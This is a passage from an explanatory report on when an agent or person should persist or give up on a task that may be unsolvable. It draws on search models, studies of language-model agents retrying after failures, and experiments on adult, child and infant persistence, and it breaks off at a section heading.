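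People did better when the story was changed so that the desk had ten drawers, two of them locked, which gave them a way to picture the places outside the desk. Eighteen of 54 new subjects gave the right numbers. In a second survey, of 109 students, 44% solved the long-term question and 67% solved the short-term one. But when Falk and colleagues gave the same people the bus problem straight afterwards, none of them solved it.

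### Approaches that cost more and more

A sensible searcher starts with the cheap possibilities. Each failure then makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, but also more expensive.

*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2025) describes the search for how malaria spreads as an example of this pattern. After Alphonse Laveran discovered the malaria parasite in 1880, researchers could look for it in soil, in water or in living hosts. Examining soil was much easier than dissecting hosts. Finding nothing in soil was a reason to doubt that the available methods could detect the parasite anywhere. But if they could detect it, it was now more likely to be in water or in a host. Ronald Ross showed in 1897 that mosquitoes carry it.

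In Benkert and Letina's model, an innovation is feasible with probability p. If it is, exactly one of infinitely many approaches leads to it, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Their costs range from low to more than any prize is worth. In each period the researcher tries as many approaches as she likes and learns for certain whether any of them works. Benkert and Letina prove that she should either never start or search in every period until she succeeds. She should start if p × V is greater than the cost of the cheapest approach. Since the innovation may not be feasible, the chance that she searches forever is more than 1 − p.

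The proof first shows that she should try the cheapest approaches first and never pause, because a cheaper approach teaches her just as much for less money and a pause only delays the payoff. If there were a last period of search, she would try every approach worth its cost in that period, up to one that only just broke even. If they all failed, the remaining approaches would become more likely to work, just as the eighth drawer did. The next approach costs almost the same as the one that broke even, so it would now be worth more than its cost. She should therefore try it, so that period wasn't the last. She can't finish the list either, because the costs rise without limit.

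As an example of this endless search, let p be 0.8, V be 100 and the cost rate be 20/(1 − x), where x is the share of approaches the researcher has already covered. If each month she tries every approach that currently looks worth its cost, her search goes as follows.

| Month | Share of approaches tried | Spending | Chance that the innovation is feasible, if all have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 27.7 | 0.50 |
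| 2 | 15% | 18.3 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 3% | 7.1 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 1.8 | 0.20 |

Each month she tries a fifth as many approaches as the month before, and she never gets beyond 93.75% of the list. The approaches get more expensive all the time, but she tries so few of them that her spending falls towards zero. This is how an endless search for a finite prize can make sense. (A researcher who planned further ahead would hold back some of the expensive approaches in case a cheaper one worked first, but she wouldn't stop either.)

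The result depends on the researcher being able to keep reducing her search without paying to keep it open. Suppose she also pays 1 a month in rent. The tests in the fourth month would bring her less than 0.1 on average after their own costs, which doesn't cover the rent, so she should quit after the third month. Most real projects have overheads like this, so the theorem better supports winding a project down slowly than never closing it.

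In other models, searches end because failure doesn't make the remaining options look better. Benkert and Letina compare their model with Martin Weitzman's from 1979, in which an agent opens boxes containing unknown prizes. Opening one box teaches the agent nothing about the others, so it stops when it has opened all the promising ones. In a standard bandit model with one uncertain project, every failure makes that project look worse.

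McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler noted in 2018 that searches often last longer than seems optimal, and suggested setting an "alarm clock" to end them. Benkert and Letina use their own result to question this advice. An outsider who sets the alarm may overlook what the failures have taught the researcher about the remaining approaches. Benkert and Letina recommend watching how intensely she searches, not just whether she is still searching. In their model, a researcher who still spends an hour a week on an old problem could well be right to continue, but it would be harder to defend one who kept trying as many approaches each month as she did in the first.

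### When the problem itself may be hard

In the desk and malaria examples, the failure of one approach makes the others look better. But if all the approaches could be failing for the same reason, one failure makes the others look worse. A mathematician whose idea for a proof isn't working may have had a bad idea, or the theorem may be hard to prove by any method. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies what the mathematician should do when she can't tell which.

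The solver in Wu's model can pay to think up a new approach at any time. Each approach is valid or flawed, independently of the others, and only work on a valid one can succeed. Success on a valid approach comes at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy than if it is hard. The solver has a fixed amount of effort at each moment, which she can divide among her approaches.

If she knows how hard the problem is, she should give each approach the same amount of work and then drop it for good. If she doesn't know, she should return to approaches she has dropped. In one of Wu's examples, an approach is valid with probability 0.75, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Taking a month as the unit of time, a valid approach succeeds on average twice a month if the problem is easy and once a month if it is hard. She works on her first approach for 1.06 months and on a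 second for another 1.06. She then divides her effort between the two for about 0.13 months before she pays for a third.

By the time she drops the first approach, the probability that it is valid has fallen from 0.75 to 0.41. While she works on the second without success, that probability rises to 0.43, even though she has done no more work on the first. This happens because the second failure raises the probability that the problem is hard from 0.60 to 0.69, and if the problem is hard, a month without success is weaker evidence against the first approach.

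As Wu points out, this doesn't mean she now expects faster progress from the old approach, because a valid approach to a hard problem works slowly. Its expected rate of success falls very slightly, from 0.518 to 0.516 a month. But the expected rate for a new approach falls much more, from 1.05 to 0.98. A new approach would still be the better one to work on, but she has to pay for it, and its advantage has shrunk. So she works on the old ones a little longer before paying. She also requires more work on every existing approach each time before she pays for another.

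Wu mentions a second reason to go back to an old approach, which applies even when the difficulty is known. If a solver tries her most promising ideas first, her new ideas get worse until an old one looks good again by comparison.

Wu's model covers the decision to quit an approach but not the decision to quit the problem, and it assumes that work takes time but is otherwise free. These assumptions matter for one of its more surprising results. If even a hard problem can be solved, the solver never stops thinking up new approaches, although she might not have started on a problem she knew to be hard. After a very long run of failures, she becomes convinced that all her current approaches are flawed. A flawed approach fails whether the problem is easy or hard, so those failures aren't evidence that it is hard, and her estimate of the difficulty drifts back to where it started. She was willing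 to pay for a new approach at the start, so she is willing again. But the drift takes a long time, and a solver who had to pay for her working hours might quit first.

Wu also considers the case in which a hard problem is impossible to solve, so the task may be unsolvable. The solver then stops paying for new approaches after a certain number. Each exhausted approach multiplies the odds that the problem is solvable by one minus the chance that an approach is valid. This is the same rule as for identical attempts, with a whole approach counting as one attempt. If she starts at even odds and three in four approaches to a solvable problem are valid, two exhausted approaches bring the probability that it is solvable down to 0.06. Wu's solver keeps working on the approaches she already has because that work is free. If it weren't, she would eventually have to give up on them too.

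After a failure, an agent can try the same approach again or switch to another. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that switching helps a language model with two attempts only when a failure is good enough evidence that it started with the worse approach. Suppose the model has one approach that works half the time and another that works a tenth of the time, and can't tell them apart. If it starts with each equally often, it solves the problem 47% of the time by staying with its first choice and 55% of the time by switching after a failure. If it starts with the better approach 80% of the time, staying gives 64% and switching still gives 55%. Choraria and colleagues didn't test this part of their theory, because it is hard to tell whether a model that writes "Wait" is changing its approach.

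### When failures spoil later attempts

So far in this report, failures have changed what the agent believes but not how well it works. For a language-model agent, a program in which a language model calls tools and reads the results, failures can change both. The agent usually keeps its failed attempts in its context, the text that the model reads before each action. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models an agent that makes more mistakes once its context contains a failure.

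Each attempt in Yang's model is a chain of steps, and a single mistake ruins it. The chance of a mistake at each step is higher on every attempt after the first. Small differences add up over a chain. With ten steps, an error rate of 11% per step gives an attempt a 0.3 chance of success, and an error rate of 21% gives it a chance of only 0.1. If the first attempt succeeds with probability q₀ and each later one with probability q₁, the chance of success within K attempts is

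1 − (1 − q₀)(1 − q₁)^(K − 1)

With q₀ = 0.3, q₁ = 0.1 and four attempts, the agent succeeds 49% of the time. If the chance of success stayed at 0.3 for every attempt, it would succeed 76% of the time.

A failed retry that was spoiled is also weaker evidence that the task is unsolvable, because it would probably have failed even if the task were solvable. A fresh failure multiplies the odds of solvability by 0.7 here, and a spoiled one only by 0.9, so it takes more than three spoiled failures to match one fresh one. If the agent starts with p = 0.6, four fresh failures lower the probability that the task is solvable to 0.26, while one fresh failure and three spoiled ones lower it only to 0.43.

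Clearing the context leaves that probability where it was, but can raise the next attempt's chance of success back to q₀. A fresh start then beats quitting when

posterior × q₀ × V > c + the extra cost of starting afresh

Let V be 100 and c be 8, and suppose a fresh start raises c to 12 because the agent has to read all the files again. After one failure, the posterior is 0.51. Another attempt in the same context has an expected value of 5.1, which is less than 8, while a fresh start has an expected value of 15.4, which is more than 12. After a second failure, the expected value of another fresh start is 12.7, still just above 12. After a third, it is 10.2, so the agent should quit. An agent that never considered clearing its context would have quit after the first failure.

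An agent can also quit too early if it mistakes spoiled failures for fresh ones. Suppose it has failed four times in the same context. A fresh start is worth 13.0, so the agent should start fresh. If it counted all four failures as though they came from fresh attempts, it would value a fresh start at only 7.9 and quit.

How much contamination affects real agents is less clear. Yang uses figures from Verdent, the maker of a coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The agent solved 76.1% of them on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every problem, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang finds that a success rate of 0.113 on each attempt after the first fits the result almost exactly, but a close fit was guaranteed because Yang adjusted one number to match one result.

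The shortfall could also arise without contamination, because the problems left after the first attempt are the hard ones. Yang accepts this explanation for two other agents, USEagent and OpenHands, which began each attempt afresh and still solved far fewer problems than they would have if their attempts were independent. USEagent solved 49.5% of its problems within five attempts, compared with a predicted 86.7%.

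Controlled experiments provide better evidence. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model makes more errors when it can see its own past errors, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Asking the models to check their work didn't fully cure it. Google's Gemma 3 12B kept working correctly for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, but this approach works only in tasks that don't depend on older information. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the models had to look up numbers and keep a running total, and larger models had the same problem, but it disappeared in "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. Agents built on reasoning models may therefore suffer less from their own mistakes. Even so, Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code, its coding agent, warn that performance gets worse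 as the context fills up.

Yang recommends always clearing the context before a retry. This follows from the model's assumption that clearing the context restores the original success rate. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), Gumaan tested six small language models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on tool calls and short programs. After a failed call, the models became more likely to make the same call again. When they had four calls to choose from, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the context, regardless of its result, and an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help.

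Deleting the failed call made exact repeats 2.6 times as common and didn't change how often the models completed their tasks. A model that always picks its most probable next word will do the same thing if it reads the same text again, so its second failure is certain after the first and provides no new evidence about the task. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong worked best, removing 76% of the effect. Gumaan concludes that the context must change after a failure in some way other than by adding the failed call.

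In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 larger open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and found that removing the failed call helped some of them and not others. Removing the call made Meta's Llama models much worse at stopping when they hit an error they couldn't fix. Keeping the failed call and adding a note about it in a new message avoided that problem, though this wasn't the best method for every model.

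Clearing an agent's context also erases its record of what it has ruled out. Someone who has found seven of the eight drawers empty has a one-in-three chance of success with the last. If she forgets which seven and picks a drawer at random, her chance is one in 24. An agent that starts afresh should therefore keep a short list of dead ends, worded so that it doesn't reproduce the failed attempts.

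### How an agent can tell which case it is in

An agent can sometimes tell from the error message whether to repeat a request. Woo and colleagues give three examples. If a data service returns the code 503, meaning it is temporarily unavailable, the agent should usually send the same request again. If an edit fails because the agent left out the text it wanted to replace, it should correct the request. If the service returns 403 because the agent lacks an access token, repeating the request can't help. Unless the agent can get a token or find another way to the data, it can conclude from that one failure that it can't solve the task, whatever its prior was.

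More often, the agent has to look at the pattern of its attempts. If each failure permanently rules out one possibility and the agent can count the rest, it is in the same position as the person at the desk. A programmer who knows that one of eight settings is probably wrong should check all eight, as long as the later ones don't take much more effort than the earlier ones. If she can always think of one more thing to check but each takes more effort than the last, she should work on the task less and less, and quit when the remaining gains no longer justify keeping it open.

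She can look for a shared difficulty by comparing how different approaches fail. If two unrelated repairs end in the same permission error, the obstacle is probably in the task. If they end in different errors, the repairs are more likely to be at fault, and a third idea is more worth trying. How long she worked on each one also matters, because an approach she dropped after ten minutes may deserve another look once the problem turns out to be harder than she thought.

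In Yang's model, an agent makes more mistakes per step in a contaminated attempt, so the attempt tends to fail earlier than the first one did. An agent that repeats a failed call word for word, or fails at a step it got through before, has reason to suspect that the problem is its context rather than the task. It can check by giving the same task to a copy that hasn't seen the failures. If the copy gets further, the agent should start afresh before it considers quitting. If the copy fails at the same point, the agent should count that failure as evidence that the task is unsolvable, without discounting it for contamination, unless the copy was bound to repeat the first attempt exactly.

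## Do adults quit when it pays to quit?

Adults playing for small sums of money usually shift their quitting point in the right direction, but often not far enough, and they tend to stay too long. Most of the evidence comes from tasks in which people wait for a reward or press buttons, because researchers can calculate the best policy for these tasks and compare people's choices with it. Researchers know much less about how people behave when a task may be impossible.

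### Waiting for a reward

A commuter at a bus stop learns something from every minute without a bus, just as the programmer learns something from every failed fix. If buses come every twelve minutes, then after eight minutes she has at most four left to wait, so she has less reason to leave than when she arrived. If most buses come promptly but a few break down, eight minutes without a bus suggests that hers has broken down, so she should become less patient as time passes.

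McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, created both situations on a laptop in a New Jersey shopping mall. Each of their 40 participants watched a yellow light that would go out after an unknown delay and pay 15 cents. At any moment, a participant could take 1 cent instead and move on to a new light. The session lasted ten minutes, with a two-second pause between lights.

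For half of the participants, the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 seconds (the uniform condition). For the rest, half of the delays were shorter than 3.6 seconds, but a quarter lasted between 16 and 90 seconds (the heavy-tailed condition). Nobody knew the pattern in advance. It determines how the average remaining wait changes:

| Seconds waited so far | Average wait still to come (uniform) | Average wait still to come (heavy-tailed) |
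|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | 19 |
| 8 | 2 | 24 |

In the uniform condition, the best policy is never to give up, which earns about $11.25 in ten minutes. In the heavy-tailed condition, giving up after about two seconds is best and earns slightly more than that, while always waiting for the light to go out earns only about $6. Always taking the cent at once earns $3 in either condition.

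Each second of waiting uses time that could earn about 1.9 cents on new lights under the best policy in either condition. The reward is worth 14 cents more than quitting, so waiting one more second is worthwhile if the light has at least about a 14% chance of going out in that second. In the heavy-tailed condition, that chance starts much higher and drops below 14% after about two seconds. In the uniform condition, it starts at only 8%, so someone who looked only one second ahead would quit immediately. But the chance rises with every second, as it did for each drawer in the desk, and the higher chances later make it worth waiting through the early seconds.

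Participants in the uniform condition earned a median of $10.69, and 12 of the 20 came within a dollar of the best possible total. The median in the heavy-tailed condition was $7.29. McGuire and Kable also estimated how long each person was willing to wait during the first 11 seconds of a delay. The medians were 9.7 seconds in the uniform condition and 3.3 in the heavy-tailed one, and the difference began to appear within about a minute of play.

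The 3.3-second median combines two opposite mistakes, which makes it look close to the best policy. Some participants often took the cent without waiting at all, which pays badly in both conditions. When McGuire and Kable left out the trials that people quit within the first second, the median in the heavy-tailed condition rose to 7.4 seconds. So once people had started to wait, they usually waited much too long.

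McGuire and Kable suggest that people may have started with a bias towards patience, wanted to find out how long a delay would last, or wanted to look consistent. They also point out that the heavy-tailed condition was harder, because people could quit too early or too late, while in the uniform condition they could only quit too early. A preference for waiting would therefore have helped people in the uniform condition and hurt them in the heavy-tailed one, even if they had learned nothing about the delays. The change during the session is better evidence of learning than the difference in earnings. In *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012), McGuire and Kable again found that people adjusted their patience to the delays they met.

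But knowing how long delays tend to last may not be enough. Lempert, Schaefer and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical information about reward timing is insufficient for promoting optimal persistence decisions*, gave people this information by describing the delays, letting them experience the delays beforehand, or showing them what would have happened had they chosen differently. In every case, people still had to learn when to quit by making the decision themselves and seeing the results.

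Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A reinforcement learning model of adaptive persistence*, show how such learning could work. Their computer model treats a delay as a series of choices between waiting and quitting, and learns from the rewards that follow each choice. With enough experience, it came close to the best policy, and they could reproduce the range of human behaviour by adjusting its settings. This sort of learning works well in a game with dozens of short trials, but it would help much less with a proof or a bug that a person attempts only once.

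People also differ in patience from the start. In *Test-retest reliability of task-based measures of voluntary persistence*, Chen, Fulford and McGuire (2022) tested 141 people twice, three weeks apart. Those who waited longer the first time tended to wait longer the second time, and people also differed consistently in how readily they adjusted to new delays.

### Is giving up a failure of self-control?

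In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. Many children start to wait and then give in. Psychologists have often treated this as a failure of self-control, since the child seems to abandon a choice that was right all along.

McGuire and Kable offered a different explanation in 2013, summarised on *Joe McGuire's research page*. The child doesn't know how long the experimenter will be away, and the expected remaining wait may grow as time passes. A child who was willing to wait at first may then be right to stop. McGuire and Kable found that people's predictions follow this pattern for several kinds of everyday delay, and they built a model that accounts for differences between children in the test.

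Suppose a child thinks the experimenter is equally likely to be on a short errand, which takes 5 minutes on average, or a long one, which averages 30. For either errand, the chance that the experimenter returns in the next minute is the same however long the child has already waited. The expected wait is 17.5 minutes at the start. After 10 minutes alone, the child should think the errand is probably long, and the expected remaining wait is 26 minutes. If a second marshmallow is worth waiting 20 minutes for but not 25, the child should start waiting and later give up, without any change in preferences or loss of willpower.

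Self-control may still matter. *Waiting for the better reward* reports that children who do better on tests of inhibition, the ability to hold back an automatic response, tend to wait longer. *Better Working Memory and Motor Inhibition in Children Who Delayed Gratification* reports a similar link. These correlations could have other causes, but *Waiting for the better reward* also describes an experiment in which children spent one and a half hours a week on group games that exercised memory and inhibition. After six to eight weeks, they were better at waiting. The games seem unlikely to have changed their beliefs about when an experimenter would return.

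Beliefs matter too, since children in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* waited less time after adults had broken commitments. But that doesn't show whether adults who keep waiting are overriding a wish to quit. In a study published in 2015, McGuire and Kable scanned people's brains during their waiting task. During identical waits, activity in a region that responds to the value of rewards changed differently depending on which pattern of delays people were used to. McGuire interprets this as evidence that people keep reassessing whether the reward is worth waiting for, rather than using willpower to override that assessment.

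Studies of brain damage can provide evidence that a region is necessary for a decision, something brain scans can't show. In *Lesions to different regions of frontal cortex have dissociable effects on voluntary persistence*, Van Geen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 28 people with frontal lobe damage. Those with damage to the same value-related region waited less overall. Those with damage to the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex or the anterior insula had trouble adjusting their waiting time to the delays they encountered. Willingness to wait and knowing when to wait therefore seem partly separate.

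Self-control may still matter. A child's beliefs may determine how long it is worth waiting, but the child still needs self-control to wait that long. The adults in McGuire and Kable's study were deciding about 15 cents and had no treat in front of them, so the study provides little evidence about resisting temptation. It does show that someone who starts waiting and then gives up may be acting rationally.

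### Leaving a poor option for good

In Sukhov and colleagues' game, a player has a fixed number of presses and one button, which gives a point with some unknown probability. She can swap it for a new button at any time without penalty, but she can't go back to an old one. Every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely for a new button, so she should expect it to give a point half the time.

Under the best policy, she never leaves a button that has had no failures and immediately leaves one with at least as many failures as successes. If a button has had some failures but more successes, she leaves if enough presses remain to make searching for a better one worthwhile.

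If the current button has had equal numbers of successes and failures, she estimates its chance of success at 0.5, the same as for a new one. She should switch because she can keep the new button if it is good and drop it if it isn't. A button with two successes and one failure has an estimate of 0.6, and she should switch if at least 12 presses remain. After nine successes and one failure, she should switch only if at least 1,385 presses remain. After nine successes and eight failures, she should switch if at least two remain.

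The decision depends on how many times she has tried a button, as well as on its estimated success rate. A button with three successes and one failure has the same estimate, two-thirds, as one with five successes and two failures. But she should leave the first only if 39 or more presses remain, and the second if 19 or more do. She has less evidence about the first button, so it has a better chance of turning out to be excellent.

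In 10,000 simulated games of 100 presses, this policy tried about nine buttons on average before settling on one. That last button earned more points than any other in more than 98% of games.

Sukhov and colleagues then recruited 3,632 people online to play the game with 100 presses, paying them a cent a point. They published their plan for collecting and analysing the data before they began. They capped the probabilities at 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7, depending on the group, so that no button was perfect, and didn't tell the players.

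People roughly followed the best policy. They stayed with a button at least 97% of the time if it hadn't failed yet, and they tried between 7.7 and 10.7 buttons on average, depending on the cap. But they were slow to leave bad buttons. When a button had failed two more times than it had succeeded, they kept it about half the time, whereas under the best policy they would already have dropped it. They still dropped 96.6% of the buttons with more failures than successes before the gap reached five.

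These figures probably understate how long some people stay. Sukhov and colleagues excluded 242 participants, some for repeatedly failing a quiz about the rules and others for keeping a button after it had at least 20 more failures than successes. The second exclusion makes sense if those players weren't paying attention, but it also removes anyone who was paying attention and couldn't give up.

People also used the number of remaining presses badly. With little time left, a player should settle for a decent button, because she has few presses left to benefit from a better one. Across all buttons with at least one failure, people quit less often towards the end, but by then many of them had good buttons. For middling buttons, with one to five successes and one to four failures, people became slightly more likely to leave as time ran out. With 50 fewer presses remaining, their odds of leaving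 were about 36% higher. In a similar analysis of the best policy's choices, the odds fell by more than 90%.

Some of the apparent persistence may be carelessness. When the best policy is always to leave, every mistake means staying too long. People's choices about middling buttons were so variable that the numbers of successes, failures and remaining presses predicted them only a little better than chance. But carelessness can't explain all of the persistence, because the same people very rarely left a button that had only succeeded.

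The stakes were also low, so some players may not have thought the choice worth much attention. If a button has succeeded once and failed three times, its estimated chance of success is one-third, compared with one-half for a new button. A player who presses it again instead of trying a new one loses about a sixth of a cent in expected points and gives up a chance to learn about another button.

These buttons varied in quality, but the game had no task that might be impossible. The experiment shows that people are slow to leave a mediocre option for a better one, but it didn't test whether they are slow to conclude that a task can't be done.

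### Resigning a game of chess

A chess position can be so bad that no move will save it, which makes resigning closer to the programmer's decision. Purohit and Srivastava (2026), in *A Metacognitive Appraisal of Quitting in Chess*, studied resignations in long games from 2020 on the chess site Lichess. Their main analysis covered 218 players. They counted any loss that didn't end in checkmate as a resignation and scored the positions with the chess program Stockfish.

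Purohit and Srivastava estimated how likely a player was to resign at each stage of an ongoing game. Stronger players were less likely to resign, and so were players facing stronger opponents. Both patterns held when they changed their definition of resignation and included more players, up to 14,300.

A strong opponent is less likely to throw away a winning position, so the effect of strong opponents is surprising if players think only about their chances. But saving a game against a strong opponent gains more rating points, so a smaller chance may still be worth playing for. Purohit and Srivastava suggest that players may also carry on to learn from the opponent, or because they think resigning is disrespectful.

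Their other findings are harder to interpret. They report that players resign less in worse positions, but this result reversed in their largest sample. Their main analysis also left out games in which Stockfish found a forced checkmate at the end, which include some of the most clearly hopeless positions. According to the abstract, a history of quitting makes further quitting more likely, but the main estimate for total past resignations is slightly negative.

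Purohit and Srivastava also conclude that a recent resignation protects against another one. But they measured the time since the last resignation, and players became less likely to resign as that time increased, so a recent resignation should make another one more likely. They have better support for their finding that players who had resigned often or recently tended to play more games than usual over the following week.

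The study can't show whether players resign too late or too early, because it doesn't calculate when they should resign. Researchers could estimate this from the same archive by finding how often players of a given strength saved a certain kind of position after playing on, and weighing that against the extra time they spent. This might overstate the chance of saving a position, since the players who carry on may be the ones who have spotted a way to do it.

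### When there is no solution to find

How long someone should spend on a puzzle that may have no solution depends partly on what else she could do with the time.

In a hypothetical timed test, a woman has a long list of anagrams, one in five of which has no solution. When she works on a solvable one, the answer is equally likely to come to her at any moment, and it takes her a minute on average. She needs 15 seconds to start on a new anagram. To solve as many as possible, she should give up on each after about a minute and a quarter, even though she will abandon 29% of the solvable ones. On the last anagram, she should keep trying for more than four minutes if she values a minute of free time at only a twentieth of a solved anagram. Spending four minutes on an unsolvable anagram would therefore be sensible at the end of the test but far too long at the beginning.

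Aspinwall and Richter (1999), cited by Sukhov and colleagues, reported that people with more optimism and self-mastery gave up on unsolvable tasks more quickly when they had alternatives. This complicates the idea that optimism makes people persist too long. Someone who is optimistic about the current task will want to stay with it, but has more reason to move on if they are also optimistic about the next one.

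Grit, which psychologists define as perseverance and passion for long-term goals, can have a similar downside. Purohit and Srivastava cite Alaoui and Fons-Rosen's (2021) experiment on this "flip side of grit" as further evidence that people persist beyond the best point to quit.

People may also find it hard to judge their own chances. In *Failure of Intuition*, most participants didn't change their strategy when a task became easier or harder for them. In a version of the experiment that removed uncertainty about their own ability, everyone switched strategy at an optimal point. The paper suggests that this uncertainty may have caused the earlier failures. Whether someone can solve a task also depends on their ability, so the same uncertainty should affect decisions to give up.

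People may also stop by accepting a worse answer instead of admitting defeat. Purohit and Srivastava describe an account by Ackerman and colleagues (2020) in which people limit their mental effort by settling for an answer that seems good enough. This can be sensible when a partial answer has some value. But an anagram with no solution has no good-enough answer, so someone who lowers her standards and writes down a word that doesn't fit has stopped working without recognising that the puzzle is unsolvable. Researchers who record only how long she worked can't tell whether she recognised this.

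### Wrong beliefs, wrong costs or a dislike of quitting?

People who stay too long may overestimate their chances, underestimate what their time is worth, or dislike quitting. It is usually impossible to tell which of these is the reason just from when they quit.

People can quit too late for different reasons, and an observer who only counts their attempts can't tell which reason applies. The programmer with p = 0.6, q = 0.2, V = 100 and c = 5 should quit after seven failures. Suppose three of her colleagues face the same problem and each quits after ten. The first is overconfident and starts with p = 0.75. The second has the right prior but treats c as 3 because she forgets some of the other things she could be doing. The third has the right prior and cost, but giving up would feel as bad to her as losing 60.

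An experimenter could identify the first colleague by asking all three how likely the bug is to be repairable. After ten failures she would say 24%, and the other two would say 14%. To separate the other two, the experimenter could multiply both the reward and the cost of each attempt by ten. If the second colleague still overlooked the same share of the cost, she would again quit after ten failures. If giving up still felt like losing 60 to the third colleague, she would quit after eight, because 60 would matter less next to the larger sums. The test would fail if her dislike of quitting grew along with the stakes.

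Sukhov and colleagues mention optimism, sunk costs and neglect of better opportunities as possible reasons why their players stayed too long, but their experiment can't separate them. Switching was free, so players weren't staying to avoid a fee. It also seems unlikely that they stayed because they noticed that the caps made new buttons worse than they had been led to expect. That would have given the group with the lowest cap the strongest reason to keep a bad button, but all three groups kept bad buttons about equally often.

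Lempert and colleagues came closer to separating beliefs from decisions, because they gave people the relevant information and still found that people needed practice. Their experiments don't show whether everyone understood the information or used it to form the right beliefs. McGuire and Kable recommended that later experiments measure people's expectations as they learn. Falk's desk problems asked only for probabilities, so they don't show when people would quit. In a better test, researchers would give people a task that might be impossible, ask them as they worked how likely they thought it was to be solvable, and record when they gave up.

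Asking people to choose a quitting point in advance would be another check. If the programmer plans to quit after seven failures and then makes three more attempts, her original estimates of p and c can't explain the extra attempts, because her plan already allowed for seven failures in a row. She may have found quitting more unpleasant than she expected, or she may have come to believe that after so many failures, success is due.

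People seem to break such plans. Purohit and Srivastava cite experiments by Bugbee and Gonzalez (2024 and 2025) in which people's stopping points matched their chosen limits poorly, and studies of gamblers who kept going well past their stated limits. They add that gamblers on a losing streak may form distorted beliefs about the next bet. So even a broken plan could result from a wrong belief or a dislike of quitting, and to tell which, the experimenter needs to ask people about their chances at the moment they pass their limit.

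## Where do people's beliefs about solvability come from?

With the numbers used so far, the programmer makes fifteen attempts before she quits if she starts out 90% sure that a bug is repairable, but only two if she starts out 30% sure. She needs this starting estimate before she can apply the stopping rule, and it usually comes from her own earlier failures or from watching other people.

### Is it me or the toy?

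If someone flips a switch and the room stays dark, she may have chosen the wrong switch or the bulb may have burned out. In the first case another person could help her, and in the second she needs another bulb.

In *16-month-olds rationally infer causes of failed actions* (2011), Gweon and Schulz tested whether infants can tell apart different causes of a failed action. An experimenter pressed a button on a green toy, which played music. She put a red toy on a cloth nearby and handed the infant either the same green toy or a yellow one that differed only in colour. The toy never worked for the infant. Of the infants with the green toy, 64% handed it to a parent. Only 21% of those with the yellow toy did so, and the rest tried to get the red one.

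The green toy had just worked for an adult, so the infant had some reason to suspect she was using it wrong, whereas the yellow toy might never have worked for anyone. But infants with the green toy might also have cared less about getting a new toy, or thought theirs had just broken and wanted a parent to fix it.

To rule this out, Gweon and Schulz gave a second set of infants the green toy after it had worked twice and failed twice for adults. Some infants saw one adult succeed both times and another fail both times. The others saw each adult who tried it succeed as often as they failed. In the first group, 13 of 19 infants turned to a parent, compared with 11 of the 36 others.

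Who succeeds and who fails matters even when the totals are the same. Suppose two adults each try the toy twice. Either the toy works half the time for anyone, or it always works for the half of adults who have the right knack and never for the rest. The chance that the first adult succeeds twice and the second fails twice is 1/16 on the first explanation and 1/4 on the second, so this pattern favours the knack by four to one. If the same adult both succeeds and fails, the knack can't be the explanation.

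What the infants had seen affected what they did after failing. The experiments don't show that it affected how long they tried, because infants pressed the button about equally often in every condition.

### Learning from someone else's effort

In *Infants make more attempts to achieve a goal*, Leonard, Lee and Schulz (2017) studied persistence in 102 infants aged 13 to 18 months. A third watched an adult struggle to get a rubber frog out of a container and a key chain off a clip before succeeding. Another third watched her succeed easily, and the rest saw no demonstration. The experimenter then made a music box play without letting the infant see how, handed it over and left the room. Its large red button did nothing. The real switch was underneath, covered in felt, and only 7% of the infants triggered it.

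Infants who had seen the struggle pressed the button more often than those who had seen an easy success or nothing, and these last two groups pressed it about equally often. A replication with 80 new infants again found more pressing after a struggle than after an easy success. But in the researchers' simulations, a study of that size detected the effect only 48% to 66% of the time, depending on the measure and the test.

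In a further experiment with 80 infants, the adult didn't make eye contact, use the infant's name or speak in the voice adults use with babies, and the effect was weaker. The difference in total presses was borderline and no longer statistically significant when Leonard and colleagues removed three infants who had pressed unusually often. The number of presses before an infant first gave up the box didn't differ reliably.

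These experiments provide better evidence that seeing a struggle makes infants try harder than that it makes them quit later. In the first experiment, infants played with the box for an average of 88 seconds after seeing a struggle and 85 seconds after seeing an easy success. The gap was larger in the replication, at 88 seconds against 76, but still not statistically significant. Infants clearly played longer after a struggle only in the experiment without eye contact.

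Seeing someone succeed after a struggle could reasonably make an observer more persistent by lowering her estimate of q, the success rate per attempt on a solvable task. The programmer, for example, should quit after four failures if she expects half of her attempts on a repairable bug to work, but after seven if she expects only one in five to work. Similarly, an adult who succeeds after a struggle gives an infant reason to think that some toys work eventually and that a few early failures are only weak evidence that a toy won't work.

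An adult's failure at a task should discourage a child much more than the child's own failure. Suppose that if the task is solvable, an adult would succeed nine times out of ten and the child one time in five, and that if it isn't, neither can succeed. One failure by the adult then multiplies the odds that the task is solvable by 0.1, which is about the effect of ten failures by the child.

Older children do seem to take adults' failures into account. In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Leonard and Schulz found that preschoolers persisted more after watching an adult persist, but only if the adult reached her goal. Julia Leonard was also lead author of a later study of 520 children aged four and five. In a Society for Research in Child Development press release, *Study: Adults' Actions, Successes, Failures, and Words Affect Young Children's Persistence*, she said that children "reasonably"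 don't persist long at tasks that adults fail. When the adults succeeded, children tried longer if the adult had worked hard and talked about the value of effort.

### Inference, imitation or excitement?

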